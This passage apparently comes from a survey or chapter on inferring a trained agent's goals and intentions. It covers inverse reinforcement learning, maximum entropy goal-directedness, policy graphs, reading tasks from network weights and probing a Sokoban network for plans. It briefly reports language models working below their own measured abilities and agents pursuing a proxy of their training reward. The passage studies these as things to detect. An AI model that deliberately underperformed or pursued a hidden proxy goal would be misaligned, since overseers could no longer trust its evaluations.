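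The robot makes a single decision, as in one-step inverse reinforcement learning for language models, which treats each answer as one choice. Longer tasks give the investigator more decisions to compare but also add new ambiguities.

### Rewards that no behaviour can separate

In 1999 Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described a large family of changes to a reward function that leave the optimal policies as they were. Assign any number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state, and add

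γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole run these additions cancel, because the potential that the agent gains on entering a state it loses again, with the matching discount, on leaving it. All that remains is −Φ of the starting state, which is the same whatever the agent does.

Suppose the robot's kitchen has a potential of 1 and every other room has a potential of 0. The new reward function adds γ to the robot's reward when it enters the kitchen and subtracts 1 when it leaves. Someone who looked only at these changes might conclude that the robot wants to be in the kitchen, although no optimal policy goes there more often than before. This result assumes that the discount in the formula is the one the agent uses, and that the potential is zero in any state where a run ends. It then holds for all transition probabilities, so changing the environment won't reveal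 which reward function is the real one, or whether someone has doubled all the rewards.

Two reward functions that lead to the same optimal behaviour in every environment make the same predictions about what an optimal agent will do, so an investigation of intent has little need to tell them apart. But their individual entries can differ, which makes it risky to read a goal off single entries in a recovered reward function. It is safer to ask which outcomes the reward function leads the agent to pursue.

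### What choosing the environment can recover

The uncertainty about the vase is different, because changing the environment would reduce it. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh studied an investigator who keeps the states and actions fixed but can set the transition probabilities at will and see the agent's optimal policy for each setting. They proved that a small, logarithmic number of such experiments is enough to recover the reward, except for its scale and a constant added to every state's reward, which cannot be determined from behaviour.

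Moving the vase, as in the section on changed scenarios, is an experiment of this sort. The short route now breaks it with probability 0.10 and the long route with probability 0.60. Each possible response cuts down the range for b, which had been −0.1 to 1.125:

| Route after the vase has moved | Remaining range for b |
|---|---|
| Short | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| Long | 0.1 to 1 |
| Ramming through | 1 to 1.125 |

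If the robot switches to the long route, the investigator can then offer it a series of choices between two actions. One delivers the parcel with probability x and never harms the vase, and the other always breaks the vase and never delivers the parcel. A robot that picks the second action values breakage at x or more. Starting with x = 0.55 halves the range, and ten such choices reduce it to less than a thousandth.

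Real investigators rarely have such freedom. Amin and Singh also considered a fixed set of environments, and showed that always choosing the one expected to be most informative does nearly as well as the best possible plan. Their assumption that the agent, like the policy oracle of Ward and colleagues, finds an optimal policy for every new environment is harder to meet. A trained network may take a bad route in an unfamiliar house out of incompetence, and if the investigator mistakes this for a preference, the experiment makes the estimate worse.

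### When the model of the agent is wrong

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate examined how much such errors matter. They assumed that the investigator knows the policy's exact probability for every action in every state, and asked when a wrong model of the agent still leads to a reward with the right optimal policies.

The noisy-rational model with β gives a usable reward for any agent whose most frequent actions in each state are exactly the optimal ones, even if the investigator uses the wrong β. A model that assumes the agent is perfectly optimal is not comparably robust to errors about the agent.

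This seems to conflict with the ten deliveries, where a wrong β made a robot whose goal was to arrive look as if its goal was to break a vase. There, the investigator could not adjust the size of the reward, because our list fixed the value of each goal at 1. In the formula, multiplying a reward by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten, so an investigator who could also vary the reward would explain the robot's consistency by a large reward for arriving.

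Assuming the wrong discount rate or transition probabilities is more dangerous, and Skalse and Abate found that the standard models are not robust to either error. For example, the agent that prefers a quicker but less reliable route does so because its training discounted later rewards. An investigator who assumes no discounting has to reject the idea that the agent wants only to arrive, and will attribute its choice to something else, such as a dislike of walking or of something along the longer route.

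### Irrational agents with any goal at all

The work described so far assumes that the investigator knows roughly how the agent turns rewards into actions. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped this assumption as well in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They describe an agent as a reward function and a planner, which can be any rule that turns reward functions into policies. Even an investigator who knows the full policy has to infer both from it alone.

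There are far too many solutions. The robot's short route fits each of these descriptions:

- It values arriving and picks the best action.
- It hates arriving and always picks the worst action by its own standards.
- It values nothing and follows a fixed habit.

Observing the robots in more environments doesn't help, because the first two behave identically in all of them, and the third can have a habit for each. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the sensible description need not be the simplest. The second robot's description differs from the first's by little more than two minus signs, and a description of the third robot's habit can be shorter than any description that separates the robot's goal from how it plans. They conclude that the investigator has to add an assumption about what counts as rational, which behaviour alone cannot supply.

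The problem is less severe for trained policies than for people, because the investigator usually knows how the policy was trained as well as how it behaves. A reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy in whatever direction raises the return, so a robot that skilfully does the opposite of what it was trained for would be very surprising. Knowledge of the training is therefore good evidence about the planner, but it is weaker evidence about the goal, because an agent can do well in training while pursuing something that was only correlated with the reward, as the agents that ran past the coin did.

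### Attributing intentions to a map of behaviour

All these methods need a model of the environment, and policy graphs build one from observation. In *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024), an investigator watches the agent, describes each state by a few readable facts, and uses counts to estimate how often the agent takes each action in each state and what happens next. The investigator needs no access to the agent's program or its reward.

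The search for goals begins with guesses, which Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues call desires. A desire consists of a set of states and an action to perform in one of them, such as putting down a bowl of soup at the serving counter. The program works backwards through the graph from the states where the agent fulfils the desire, and computes the probability that the agent will fulfil it from each other state. If this probability reaches a commitment threshold that the investigator chooses, the program attributes to the agent in that state the intention to fulfil the desire.

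Two figures then measure how good the guesses were: the share of time in which the agent has at least one attributed intention, and how often it fulfils an attributed intention. A lower threshold raises the first figure and usually lowers the second.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tried this on Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait, and serve the soup. They observed 1,500 games for each graph and guessed three desires: to start a pot, to add onions to it, and to serve. With a threshold of 0.5, the results varied widely between agents and kitchens.

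In a kitchen where the cooks must pass ingredients over a counter, one trained agent had an attributed intention 77% of the time and fulfilled it in 91% of cases. Its partner had none, because it could reach neither the pot nor the serving counter. A desire such as putting an onion on the counter for the other cook might have explained the partner's behaviour. In a small kitchen with a single pot, the agents that specialised in serving had an attributed intention only about 15% of the time and seemed idle otherwise.

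If the agent spends long stretches without any attributed intention, the investigator proposes new desires for those stretches. If it often drops an intention, the cause may be a competing aim, a poor policy, or a state description that omits something important. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Graphs and Intention*, trace one such case. A cook holding an empty dish in front of a finished pot had only a 0.505 probability of serving the soup. Its partner also tended to fetch a dish at such moments and then got stuck with it, so about half the time the cook let the partner serve.

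The graphs can also show that an agent contributes nothing. In another kitchen, a pair earned a respectable score, but one agent did all the work and the other was never in a position to fulfil any of the three desires.

The intention value is the reachability probability p, estimated from observation, and it is just as hard to interpret on its own. Suppose the delivery robot's two desires are arriving and breaking the vase. Their values on the short route are 0.95 and 0.60, so with a threshold of 0.5 the robot counts as intending both, even if it was trained only to arrive. An Overcooked agent that pressed buttons at random also fulfilled its attributed intentions reliably, because they were attributed in states where luck was enough to fulfil them. The only warning was the small share of time it spent in such states, below 0.1% in the small kitchen.

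The graph cannot provide the missing pmax and pmin because it leaves out the actions that the agent never took, as does the Markov chain that COOL-MC builds. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot be used to reason about untried actions without further assumptions, and they suggest having agents explore those actions deliberately. Until agents do so, a policy graph is more useful for finding possible goals than for testing them.

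### Guessing the destination before the agent arrives

An investigator may have only part of a trajectory, or may want to know the goal in time to intervene. The longer the path, the more the calculation depends on a term that is easy to overlook. Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, write the probability of a goal g after a path τ as

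P(g | τ) ∝ P(g) × exp(total reward of τ under g) / Z(g).

This follows from maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the agent seeks reward but otherwise acts as randomly as possible. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, a measure of how well any goal explains a policy, uses the same assumption. Z(g) is the sum of exp(total reward) over all possible paths, weighted by how readily the environment produces them. Z(g) is large for goals that are easy to reach, so a path that ends at such a goal is weaker evidence for that goal.

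All the information about rejected alternatives enters the inverse planning formula through Z, the sum in the denominator. If we leave Z out in the robot example, the destination gets a probability of 0.97 whether or not ramming is possible. That happens to be correct when ramming is possible, but the correct probability is 0.39 when it isn't.

An earlier method infers the reward from the states a demonstrator visits, without such a correction. Wantlin and colleagues prove that this method can attribute one agent's behaviour to another agent's reward. Their system first trains on its own by choosing rarely visited states as goals and learning to reach them. Because these goals are already known, a second network can be trained to recover them from the resulting paths. The system then infers a goal from a new demonstration and heads for it. It imitated simulated robots better than the earlier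 method in every goal-reaching task they tried, and its estimate of the goal became more precise as it saw more of the demonstration.

The system also did well at imitating simulated four-legged robots that had learned to run, jump or flip. These robots had been rewarded for moving in a certain way, not for reaching an end state. The system summarised each by a goal made up of a position and a velocity. A goal can therefore be good enough for copying an agent even if it played no part in the agent's training.

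*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, November 2026) directly compares inverse planning with a trained network, using simulated pedestrians who walk to one of 24 destinations. Each pedestrian has stable preferences and may wrongly believe that some places are closed. The network receives part of the current walk and 15 earlier ones by the same pedestrian, and estimates the preferences and beliefs before it predicts the destination. The inverse planner combines the pedestrian's past visits with a noisy-rational model of walking. The table gives the share of walks for which each method's first guess was right.

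| Part of the walk seen | Inverse planning | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30.2% | 31.7% |
| 50% | 34.8% | 36.3% |
| 60% | 38.1% | 40.6% |
| 100% | 93.1% | 55.6% |

Guessing at random would be right about 4% of the time, and always naming the pedestrian's most frequent destination would be right 12% of the time. Halfway through the walk, both methods do much better than this but are still wrong in nearly two cases out of three. The network's lead at that point is about seven of the 480 test walks. For pedestrians who were not in its training data, the network was less accurate than the other method, at 36.1% against 40.4%.

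The large gap at the end has two causes. The simulated pedestrians take nearly the shortest path, as the inverse planner assumes, so a complete walk almost always reveals the destination. The network averages over all the steps observed so far, with no extra weight on the last one. Doering and colleagues therefore treat inverse planning as an approximate upper limit. They designed the network for cases where nobody knows how the agent moves, but training it required the true preferences and beliefs behind thousands of simulated walks, and no such labels exist for real people. An investigator who already has the MDP and a policy to query has the same advantage as the inverse planner and little reason to give it up.

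### Reading the task from the weights

It may be possible to find a policy's goal without observing its behaviour. Takehi and colleagues at MIT gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of four small game-playing networks as plain text, and it named the game each one played. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated the experiment with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, using new networks, several attempts for each and grading rules fixed in advance.

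Each of the four networks had learned to play an Atari game and consisted of 13,586 numbers. All four took the console's 128 bytes of memory as input and had the same 18 outputs, so a network's shape did not reveal its game. Claude could not run the networks and received no list of candidate games. It named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts. It identified Pong and Freeway every time and Breakout in four attempts out of five, but never identified Ms. Pac-Man.

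In its successful answers, Claude first identified the few memory bytes with unusually large weights and the actions that the output layer favoured. It then matched these to what it remembered about the games, such as which byte holds the ball's position in Breakout. Kundu checked the first step against the actual weights and found it almost entirely accurate. For Ms. Pac-Man, Claude also found the important bytes but did not recall what they stood for.

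Claude did much worse on four simpler control tasks. Kundu had padded the networks to a common size, which happened to match that of a well-known task called LunarLander, and Claude answered LunarLander in 26 of 28 attempts. Only 7 of the 20 main attempts were right, five of them on the actual LunarLander network. A second size, chosen to avoid this, turned out to match another known task, and Claude was right in 6 of 20 attempts. In that version, Claude was right all seven times that it mentioned unused inputs or padding, and wrong all 21 times that it did not. It did recognise all ten untrained networks in the study as untrained, so it did not assign a task to every network.

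Claude's stated confidence was a useful guide on the Atari games, where it averaged 0.71 for right answers and 0.23 for wrong ones. It was misleading in the first version of the control tasks, where it was about 0.82 even for wrong answers. As with inverse planning, a strong prior can lead to a confident answer from very little evidence.

Identifying the task also doesn't establish the policy's goal. Someone who recognised CoinRun from the weights of the agents that ran past the coin would naturally say that the agents were trying to reach the coin. The first of Claude's two steps is more relevant to intention. If the weights showed that a policy hardly responds to the coin's position, that would be evidence against the coin being its goal, whatever game it had learned to play.

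## Measuring how well any goal explains the policy

Every policy fits some reward function, so a search for an agent's goal always returns an answer, even if the agent acts at random. An investigator therefore also needs to measure how well that goal predicts the agent's actions. If the best candidate goal predicts them little better than guessing does, the agent may have no meaningful goal.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned this idea into a calculation. It described a system either as a device, which follows a fixed rule from inputs to outputs, or as an agent, which optimises some function, and used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each description from the system's behaviour alone. More recent measures keep Dennett's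 idea but make the comparison in other ways.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal's predictions with uniform guessing. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), applies to a policy and a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The calculation has three steps:

1. For every average utility that some policy can attain, find the most random policy that attains it.
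2. Score each of these policies as a predictor of the agent, by averaging the logarithm of the probability it gives to the agent's actions.
3. Take the best score and subtract the score of uniform guessing.

Because the first step covers every level of utility, the measure can recognise an agent that pursues a goal badly. Taking the most random policy at each level avoids assuming anything about the agent except how well it does. For a single decision, these policies have the same form as the noisy-rational agent in inverse planning, so the whole calculation comes down to finding the inverse temperature β that fits best:

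MEG = max over β of E[log P_β(a | s) − log(1/n)]

Here n is the number of actions and E is the average over the agent's behaviour. If there are several decisions, their terms are added.

In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best predictor assigns 80% probability to the mouse going towards the cheese, which requires β = log 2. Its average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with log 0.5 = −0.69 for guessing at random, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum, because a model with a large enough β predicts its behaviour almost perfectly.

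A score of 0.19 per move means each observed move typically multiplies the odds favouring the cheese-seeking model over random guessing by about 1.2, and ten moves together multiply them by about 7.

### The robot's scores

The delivery robot always takes the short route. The table compares its maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) with its intention quotient. The intention quotient measures where the agent's chance of reaching a target falls between the lowest and highest achievable chances.

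| Comparison set | Destination quotient | Destination MEG | Vase quotient | Vase MEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three actions | 1 | 1.10 | 0.56 | 0.004 |
| Without ramming | 1 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.69 |
| All three and staying put | 1 | 1.39 | 0.60 | 0.09 |

With all three actions available, the goal of arriving predicts the robot's choice perfectly, so the destination's MEG is log 3, the maximum. The goal of breaking the vase predicts almost nothing, because the short route is neither the most nor the least likely to break it. The best-fitting model gives that route a probability of 0.335, barely above the one-third probability under a uniform random choice. MEG gives a much clearer answer here than the thresholds of Cano Córdoba and colleagues, under which the evidence was insufficient for both targets.

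MEG is less helpful when ramming is not an option. The short route is then the best choice for both goals, so both score log 2. The earlier thresholds favoured the vase because the choice of route affects the vase far more than it affects arrival. MEG does not reflect this difference, because a larger β can make up for a smaller effect. If the short route improved the chance of arriving by only one in a million, the destination would still score log 2. An investigator who cares how much influence the agent had should therefore report agency alongside MEG.

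The two scores also differ for slightly suboptimal behaviour. A robot that always took the long route would have a quotient of 0.89 for arriving but a MEG of only 0.22 out of 1.10. An agent that wants to arrive should choose the short route more often than the long one, however noisy its choices are, so the goal is a poor fit for a robot that always takes the long one.

### What the definition guarantees

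MacDermott and colleagues proved that adding a constant to the utility function, or multiplying it by any number except zero, leaves MEG unchanged. This would not hold if the investigator fixed β in advance. With β = 1, the average log probability for the mouse that always finds the cheese is −0.13, and doubling the utilities raises it to −0.018, although neither the mouse nor its goal has changed.

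They also proved that MEG lies between 0 and the sum of log n over all decisions. A policy that acts uniformly at random scores 0, and one that is uniquely optimal for the utility function scores the maximum. The random walker on the ring, for which the quotient was misleading, therefore has a MEG of 0 for every goal. MEG is also 0, and the quotient undefined, when the agent's decisions cannot affect the utility.

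The maximum score grows with the number of decisions, so scores from problems of different sizes can't be compared directly. If we model ten identical deliveries as ten decisions, the destination's score rises from 1.10 to 10.99. As in inverse planning, the higher score greatly overstates the evidence if the policy is deterministic.

The result about multiplication also holds for negative numbers, so an agent that minimises a utility function scores as high as one that maximises it. The search for the best predictor includes policies with a negative β, which do worse than chance. For example, a robot that always took the long route would break the vase as rarely as possible and score 1.10 for the vase, the same as a robot that always rammed its way through. MEG measures how unlikely an agent's result is to be an accident, whether the result is good or bad.

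To distinguish pursuing an outcome from avoiding it, MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative if the agent achieves less utility than a random policy. A random robot breaks the vase with probability 0.57, so the careful robot would score −1.10 and the ramming one +1.10. Investigations of harm need this version because otherwise a driver that did everything it could to avoid a pedestrian could look as suspicious as one that aimed at them.

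### When nobody knows the utility function

If the goal is unknown, the investigator can compute MEG for a class of utility functions and take the highest score. The investigator can specify the class by naming only the variables that might matter and allowing every utility function over them. In the example of the mouse and the cheese, this leaves three cases: the mouse likes getting the cheese, dislikes it or is indifferent.

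The choice of variables can decide the result. If the variables include the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend using other variables, such as the states of an MDP, and point out that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would reveal little.

Even when the utility function leaves out the actions, the score can be uninformative. Suppose we allow any utility function that is the sum of a value for arriving and a value for breaking the vase. Each of the robot's three actions is then the best choice for some value of breakage. A robot that always takes the same action therefore scores log 3 whichever action it is, so we learn nothing about its goal from the score. The score may also be misleadingly low if we omit the variable that the agent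 cares about. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as proof that the agent has none.

Another of their theorems shows that if an agent's decisions affect a target only through certain intermediate variables, the agent scores at least as high for those variables as for the target. For example, an agent that works towards some state of the world next week must also appear to work towards some state of it tomorrow. An investigator can therefore look for signs of the longer-term goal in tomorrow's state, but a high score can't show whether an outcome is the agent's final aim or a step on the way.

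### Computing the score on a cliff

For tasks with many steps, MacDermott and colleagues use an algorithm called soft value iteration. It works backwards from the last step, like ordinary value iteration, but models the agent as choosing noisily at later steps too, instead of always taking the best action. The program compares the model's average utility with the agent's, then raises β if the agent does better and lowers β if the agent does worse. The fit has a single peak as β varies, so this procedure finds the best β.

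If the utility function is unknown, a neural network can represent it, and the program adjusts the network together with β. This search may get stuck before it reaches the best fit, so it gives only a lower bound on MEG. Both versions require running different policies in the environment, so recordings of the agent alone are not enough to calculate MEG.

MacDermott and colleagues tried the algorithms on CliffWorld, a 4 × 10 grid. The agent must get from one top corner to the other, and wind may push it towards a cliff along the top edge. Each step on a goal square earns 10 points, each step on a cliff square loses 10, and any other step loses 1. The researchers enlarged the goal from one square to four and scored an optimal policy for each version.

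| Goal squares | MEG for the true reward | MEG with unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the policy was aiming for it. The score for the true reward therefore falls as the goal grows, apart from a small rise at the end. The score with unknown utility stays high because the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts the policy better than the true reward does. As a result, the search selects a narrower goal than the one the policy was optimised for.

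In another experiment, the agent took a random action a fixed share of the time. At 10%, its score was 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 with unknown utility, and at 50% the scores were 0.20 and 2.9. An optimal agent scores 37.8 for the true reward, so the drop to 2.4 is surprisingly large for so little randomness. The likely reason is that the noisy-rational model assigns a low probability to serious mistakes, whereas this agent's random actions include steps off the cliff as often as harmless detours. A low MEG can therefore mean that the agent makes a different kind of mistake from the one the model assumes.

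### Policies that suit many goals

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a measure that does not depend on one best-fitting goal. They compare two ways of generating a policy. The first draws random rewards and finds an optimal policy for them, and the second picks a random action in every state. The goal-directedness of a policy π is

G(π) = P(π | random rewards) / P(π | random actions).

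A policy with G above 1 is more typical of agents that optimise something than of agents that act arbitrarily.

This can give very different results from MEG. Suppose we draw a value for arriving and a value for breaking the vase, each uniformly between −1 and 1. The long route is then best in 43% of draws, ramming in 42% and the short route in 15%, because the short route suits only agents that want to arrive and don't much mind breaking the vase. Random choice picks each action a third of the time, so our robot, which takes the short route, has a G of 0.45. It looks less goal-directed than chance, although the goal of arriving predicts its choice perfectly. G is high for policies that serve many possible goals, so it is weak evidence of whether an agent has one particular goal.

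In most environments, nobody can calculate the two probabilities directly. Xu and Rivera instead generate equal numbers of policies in the two ways and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a probability p that a policy came from random rewards, then G = p / (1 − p). They also generate policies from sparse rewards, which are close to zero in most places, because such rewards are simpler to describe and should require more foresight.

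The first test of this used 10,000 small random MDPs with 10 states and 4 actions, in which the agent could always stay where it was. The most useful clue was how often a policy stayed put. Policies optimised for some reward did so less often and tended to move to states with more ways out. However, the classifiers could not reliably distinguish sparse rewards from ordinary ones. In less structured MDPs, optimal policies were spread so evenly over all possible policies that they were hard to distinguish from random ones.

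The tests in a larger taxi game were less encouraging. The classifiers learned to tell policies trained on sparse rewards from those trained on ordinary ones, but their ratings hardly changed when Xu and Rivera altered 70 to 80 actions in some policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The same happened when they replaced every action with a different one but made sure the taxi still stayed put whenever it had before. Xu and Rivera conclude that the classifiers were probably measuring how often the taxi stayed put.

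For language models, Xu and Rivera replaced sparse rewards with a sparse training signal. They trained versions of Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems, using either every token (a word or part of a word) or only one or ten random tokens per answer. A classifier given the models' internal activity ranked them correctly by sparsity, even when the models had trained on a different set of problems. This shows that the training signal leaves a detectable trace, but not that the trace is related to pursuing goals. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that they have no independent way of knowing how goal-directed their models are.

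### Unable or not trying

An agent may predictably fail at a task because it lacks the skill, the effort or the goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn that ability can distort any measure based on behaviour. Their agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to walk to a marked square on a grid, chose optimal moves less often as the grids became larger and had more walls, although its instructions were the same.

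Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing an agent with what its own abilities would allow:

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance)

The formula resembles the intention quotient, but the bottom of the scale is a random policy instead of the worst one, and the top is the best that this agent could do. If random towers of blocks average 15 cm, and the agent could build one of 18 cm but builds one of 17 cm, its score is 2/3. An unskilled agent can therefore score 1 if it does its best.

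To estimate a model's abilities, Everitt and colleagues split a task into parts and tested each part separately. In one task, the model is given three to five blocks and has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It can measure each block any number of times, but each reading has a random error of about 10%. They first asked the model only to find the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it always measured that carefully. Other tasks required dividing the blocks into two towers of similar height, sometimes with random disturbances and irrelevant text.

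The researchers tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, all since superseded. Most did not make full use of their abilities, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each only once and built a poor tower. The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a stable property of each model.

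The models might also have done worse because the larger tasks involved more text. To check this, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the parts one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better than on the undivided task, so length did not fully explain the low scores. A model could still score low because it failed to work out how the parts fit together, or because it had learned in training to finish quickly. The score covers only the goal in the prompt, so it cannot detect a goal that nobody gave the model.

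Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even when encouraged, the model fell short of its abilities. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar imbalance in five models, with discouraging prompts reliably reducing effort and performance and encouraging ones having mixed effects. The effect of discouragement is hard to interpret, though, because a model may take "there is no point in trying hard" as an instruction to do less.

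### Does the agent have the goal, or only the observer?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no such measure can be objective. Some of its counterexamples to MEG concern goals that the agent can't influence. If the maze contains no cheese, every strategy is equally good, so wandering about is indistinguishable from seeking cheese. The same is true if the mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. This is a serious objection to the perfect-information definition, but MEG sensibly gives a score of 0 in both cases, because when every policy has the same average utility, the most random policy that attains it is uniform guessing.

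A harder problem is how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now or secure it for later. One can always add another condition to a goal, and the behaviour may fit equally well with or without it. This problem arose in CliffWorld, where a policy optimised for four goal squares looked as if its goals were only the nearest ones.

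Defenders of the measures can answer that an experiment can often separate two such goals, for instance by replacing the cheese with another food. If no experiment could separate them, the difference doesn't matter for predicting what the agent does. But someone still has to think of the right experiment, and Rajcic and Søgaard are right that precise definitions become impractical outside toy problems.

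Another objection is that the models behind MEG treat the agent as if it were alone. When two mice compete for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations quickly become intractable. An investigator examining one trained policy can often avoid this by treating the other agent's policy as part of the environment. This works if that policy is known and fixed, but not if the other agent learns or changes its strategy in response.

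Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the agent does not solve the problem either. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that classifiers given the raw weights did no better than chance at identifying the task. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. That conclusion is too broad for one experiment, and Claude's later success with the Atari networks shows that at least the task can sometimes be read from the weights.

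Rajcic and Søgaard mainly argue that a score describes how well a system fits a chosen model, and is not a property of the system alone. MacDermott and colleagues could accept much of this, since Dennett's account also ties goals to their usefulness in prediction. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on how AI agents respond to human override, replies that the measure makes the interpretation explicit by specifying the candidate goals. Rajcic and Søgaard do not reject the measures as practical tools, provided investigators state their assumptions and use them only in suitable settings.

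Even with explicit assumptions, we still have to decide which goals are worth attributing. Abel and colleagues give the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees and could be said to have that as its goal. It would get the maximum MEG score, because that goal predicts its output perfectly. Likewise, if the delivery robot takes the short route out of habit, it scores as high for the goal of arriving as a robot that weighed up all three actions.

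A high score is much better evidence of a goal when the agent had to act differently in different situations to achieve it. For example, a mouse that always turns left scores 0.69 for seeking cheese if the cheese is always on the left. If the cheese may be on either side, the same mouse finds it only half the time and scores 0.

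## Looking for a plan inside the network

A mouse that finds the cheese wherever it lies gets a high score for seeking cheese, but the score does not show how the mouse finds it. The mouse may work out a route each time, or it may have a stored turn for every cheese position. Changing the environment would not distinguish these possibilities, because a larger table of stored turns could cover the changed environments too.

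An agent that solves thousands of unfamiliar puzzles cannot, in practice, have stored all their solutions, because the table would be too large. It may still choose moves by rules of thumb, without considering anything past the next move. To tell whether it plans ahead, researchers have to examine what the network computes before it selects an action.

### What would count as a plan

In reinforcement learning, "planning" has usually meant consulting a world model, a component that predicts what each action leads to. The game-playing program MuZero, for example, uses one to simulate many possible continuations before each move. Model-free agents have no such component. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore propose criteria that any agent could meet. An agent plans if it:

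1. forms plans, which are sequences of possible future actions;
2. evaluates them by predicting their consequences;
3. chooses its present action under their influence.

A lookup table fails all three criteria. An agent can meet them whatever outcome its plan is meant to achieve.

Bush and colleagues test for planning in three steps. They look for representations of future moves in the network's internal activity, track how these change as the network computes, and alter them to see whether the agent behaves differently.

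### Future moves in a Sokoban network

Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four goal squares in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a model-free design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three layers, each holding 32 numbers for every square of the board, and it carries these numbers over from one move to the next. Before each move, the network runs through its layers three times, in passes called ticks. The trained agent solved 97.3% of levels it had not been trained on.

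DRC agents were already known to behave as if they plan, since they solve more levels when the experimenter makes them wait before moving. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a gain of 4.7% for a network that receives the first observation ten times. A lookup table would gain nothing from waiting, but rules of thumb that need several ticks to settle might.

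Bush and colleagues looked for the plan itself using probes, which are small models trained to extract a chosen piece of information from a network's internal activity. For every square, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next move onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both could also predict "never". The correct predictions depend on what the agent does during the rest of the game.

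The basic probe only takes weighted sums of the 32 numbers at one square, so it can hardly work out a route by itself. As a control, Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the board instead of the network's activity. The table shows F1 scores for the last layer, averaged over the five possible answers. An F1 score of 1 means the probe finds every case and raises no false alarms.

| Prediction | Network, one square | Board, one square | Network, 3 × 3 squares | Board, 3 × 3 squares |
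|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's moves | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box pushes | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

Adding the neighbouring squares improves the probe on the board much more than the probe on the network. The network therefore seems to store its information about each square in the numbers for that square.

Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network instead stores a list of its next actions. They trained probes on a whole layer to predict the action one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many weights as the single-square probes but beat their control only slightly. The plan resembles a map with arrows on it more than a list of moves. An investigator who looked only for a list might have concluded that the network had no plan.

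### Why decoding is not enough

A year earlier, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) had compared four Sokoban agents in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Two of them, MuZero and the similar Thinker, plan explicitly with a world model. The other two were a DRC agent and IMPALA, a model-free agent that they class as non-planning. For each agent, they trained a separate network to predict its next five actions, and counted a prediction as correct only if it got all five right.

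The predictor was right 40% of the time for MuZero when given only the current state and action, and 87% of the time when also given the continuation that MuZero had explored most. Thinker's plans helped about as much. The DRC agent's internal activity improved predictions moderately, but so did IMPALA's.

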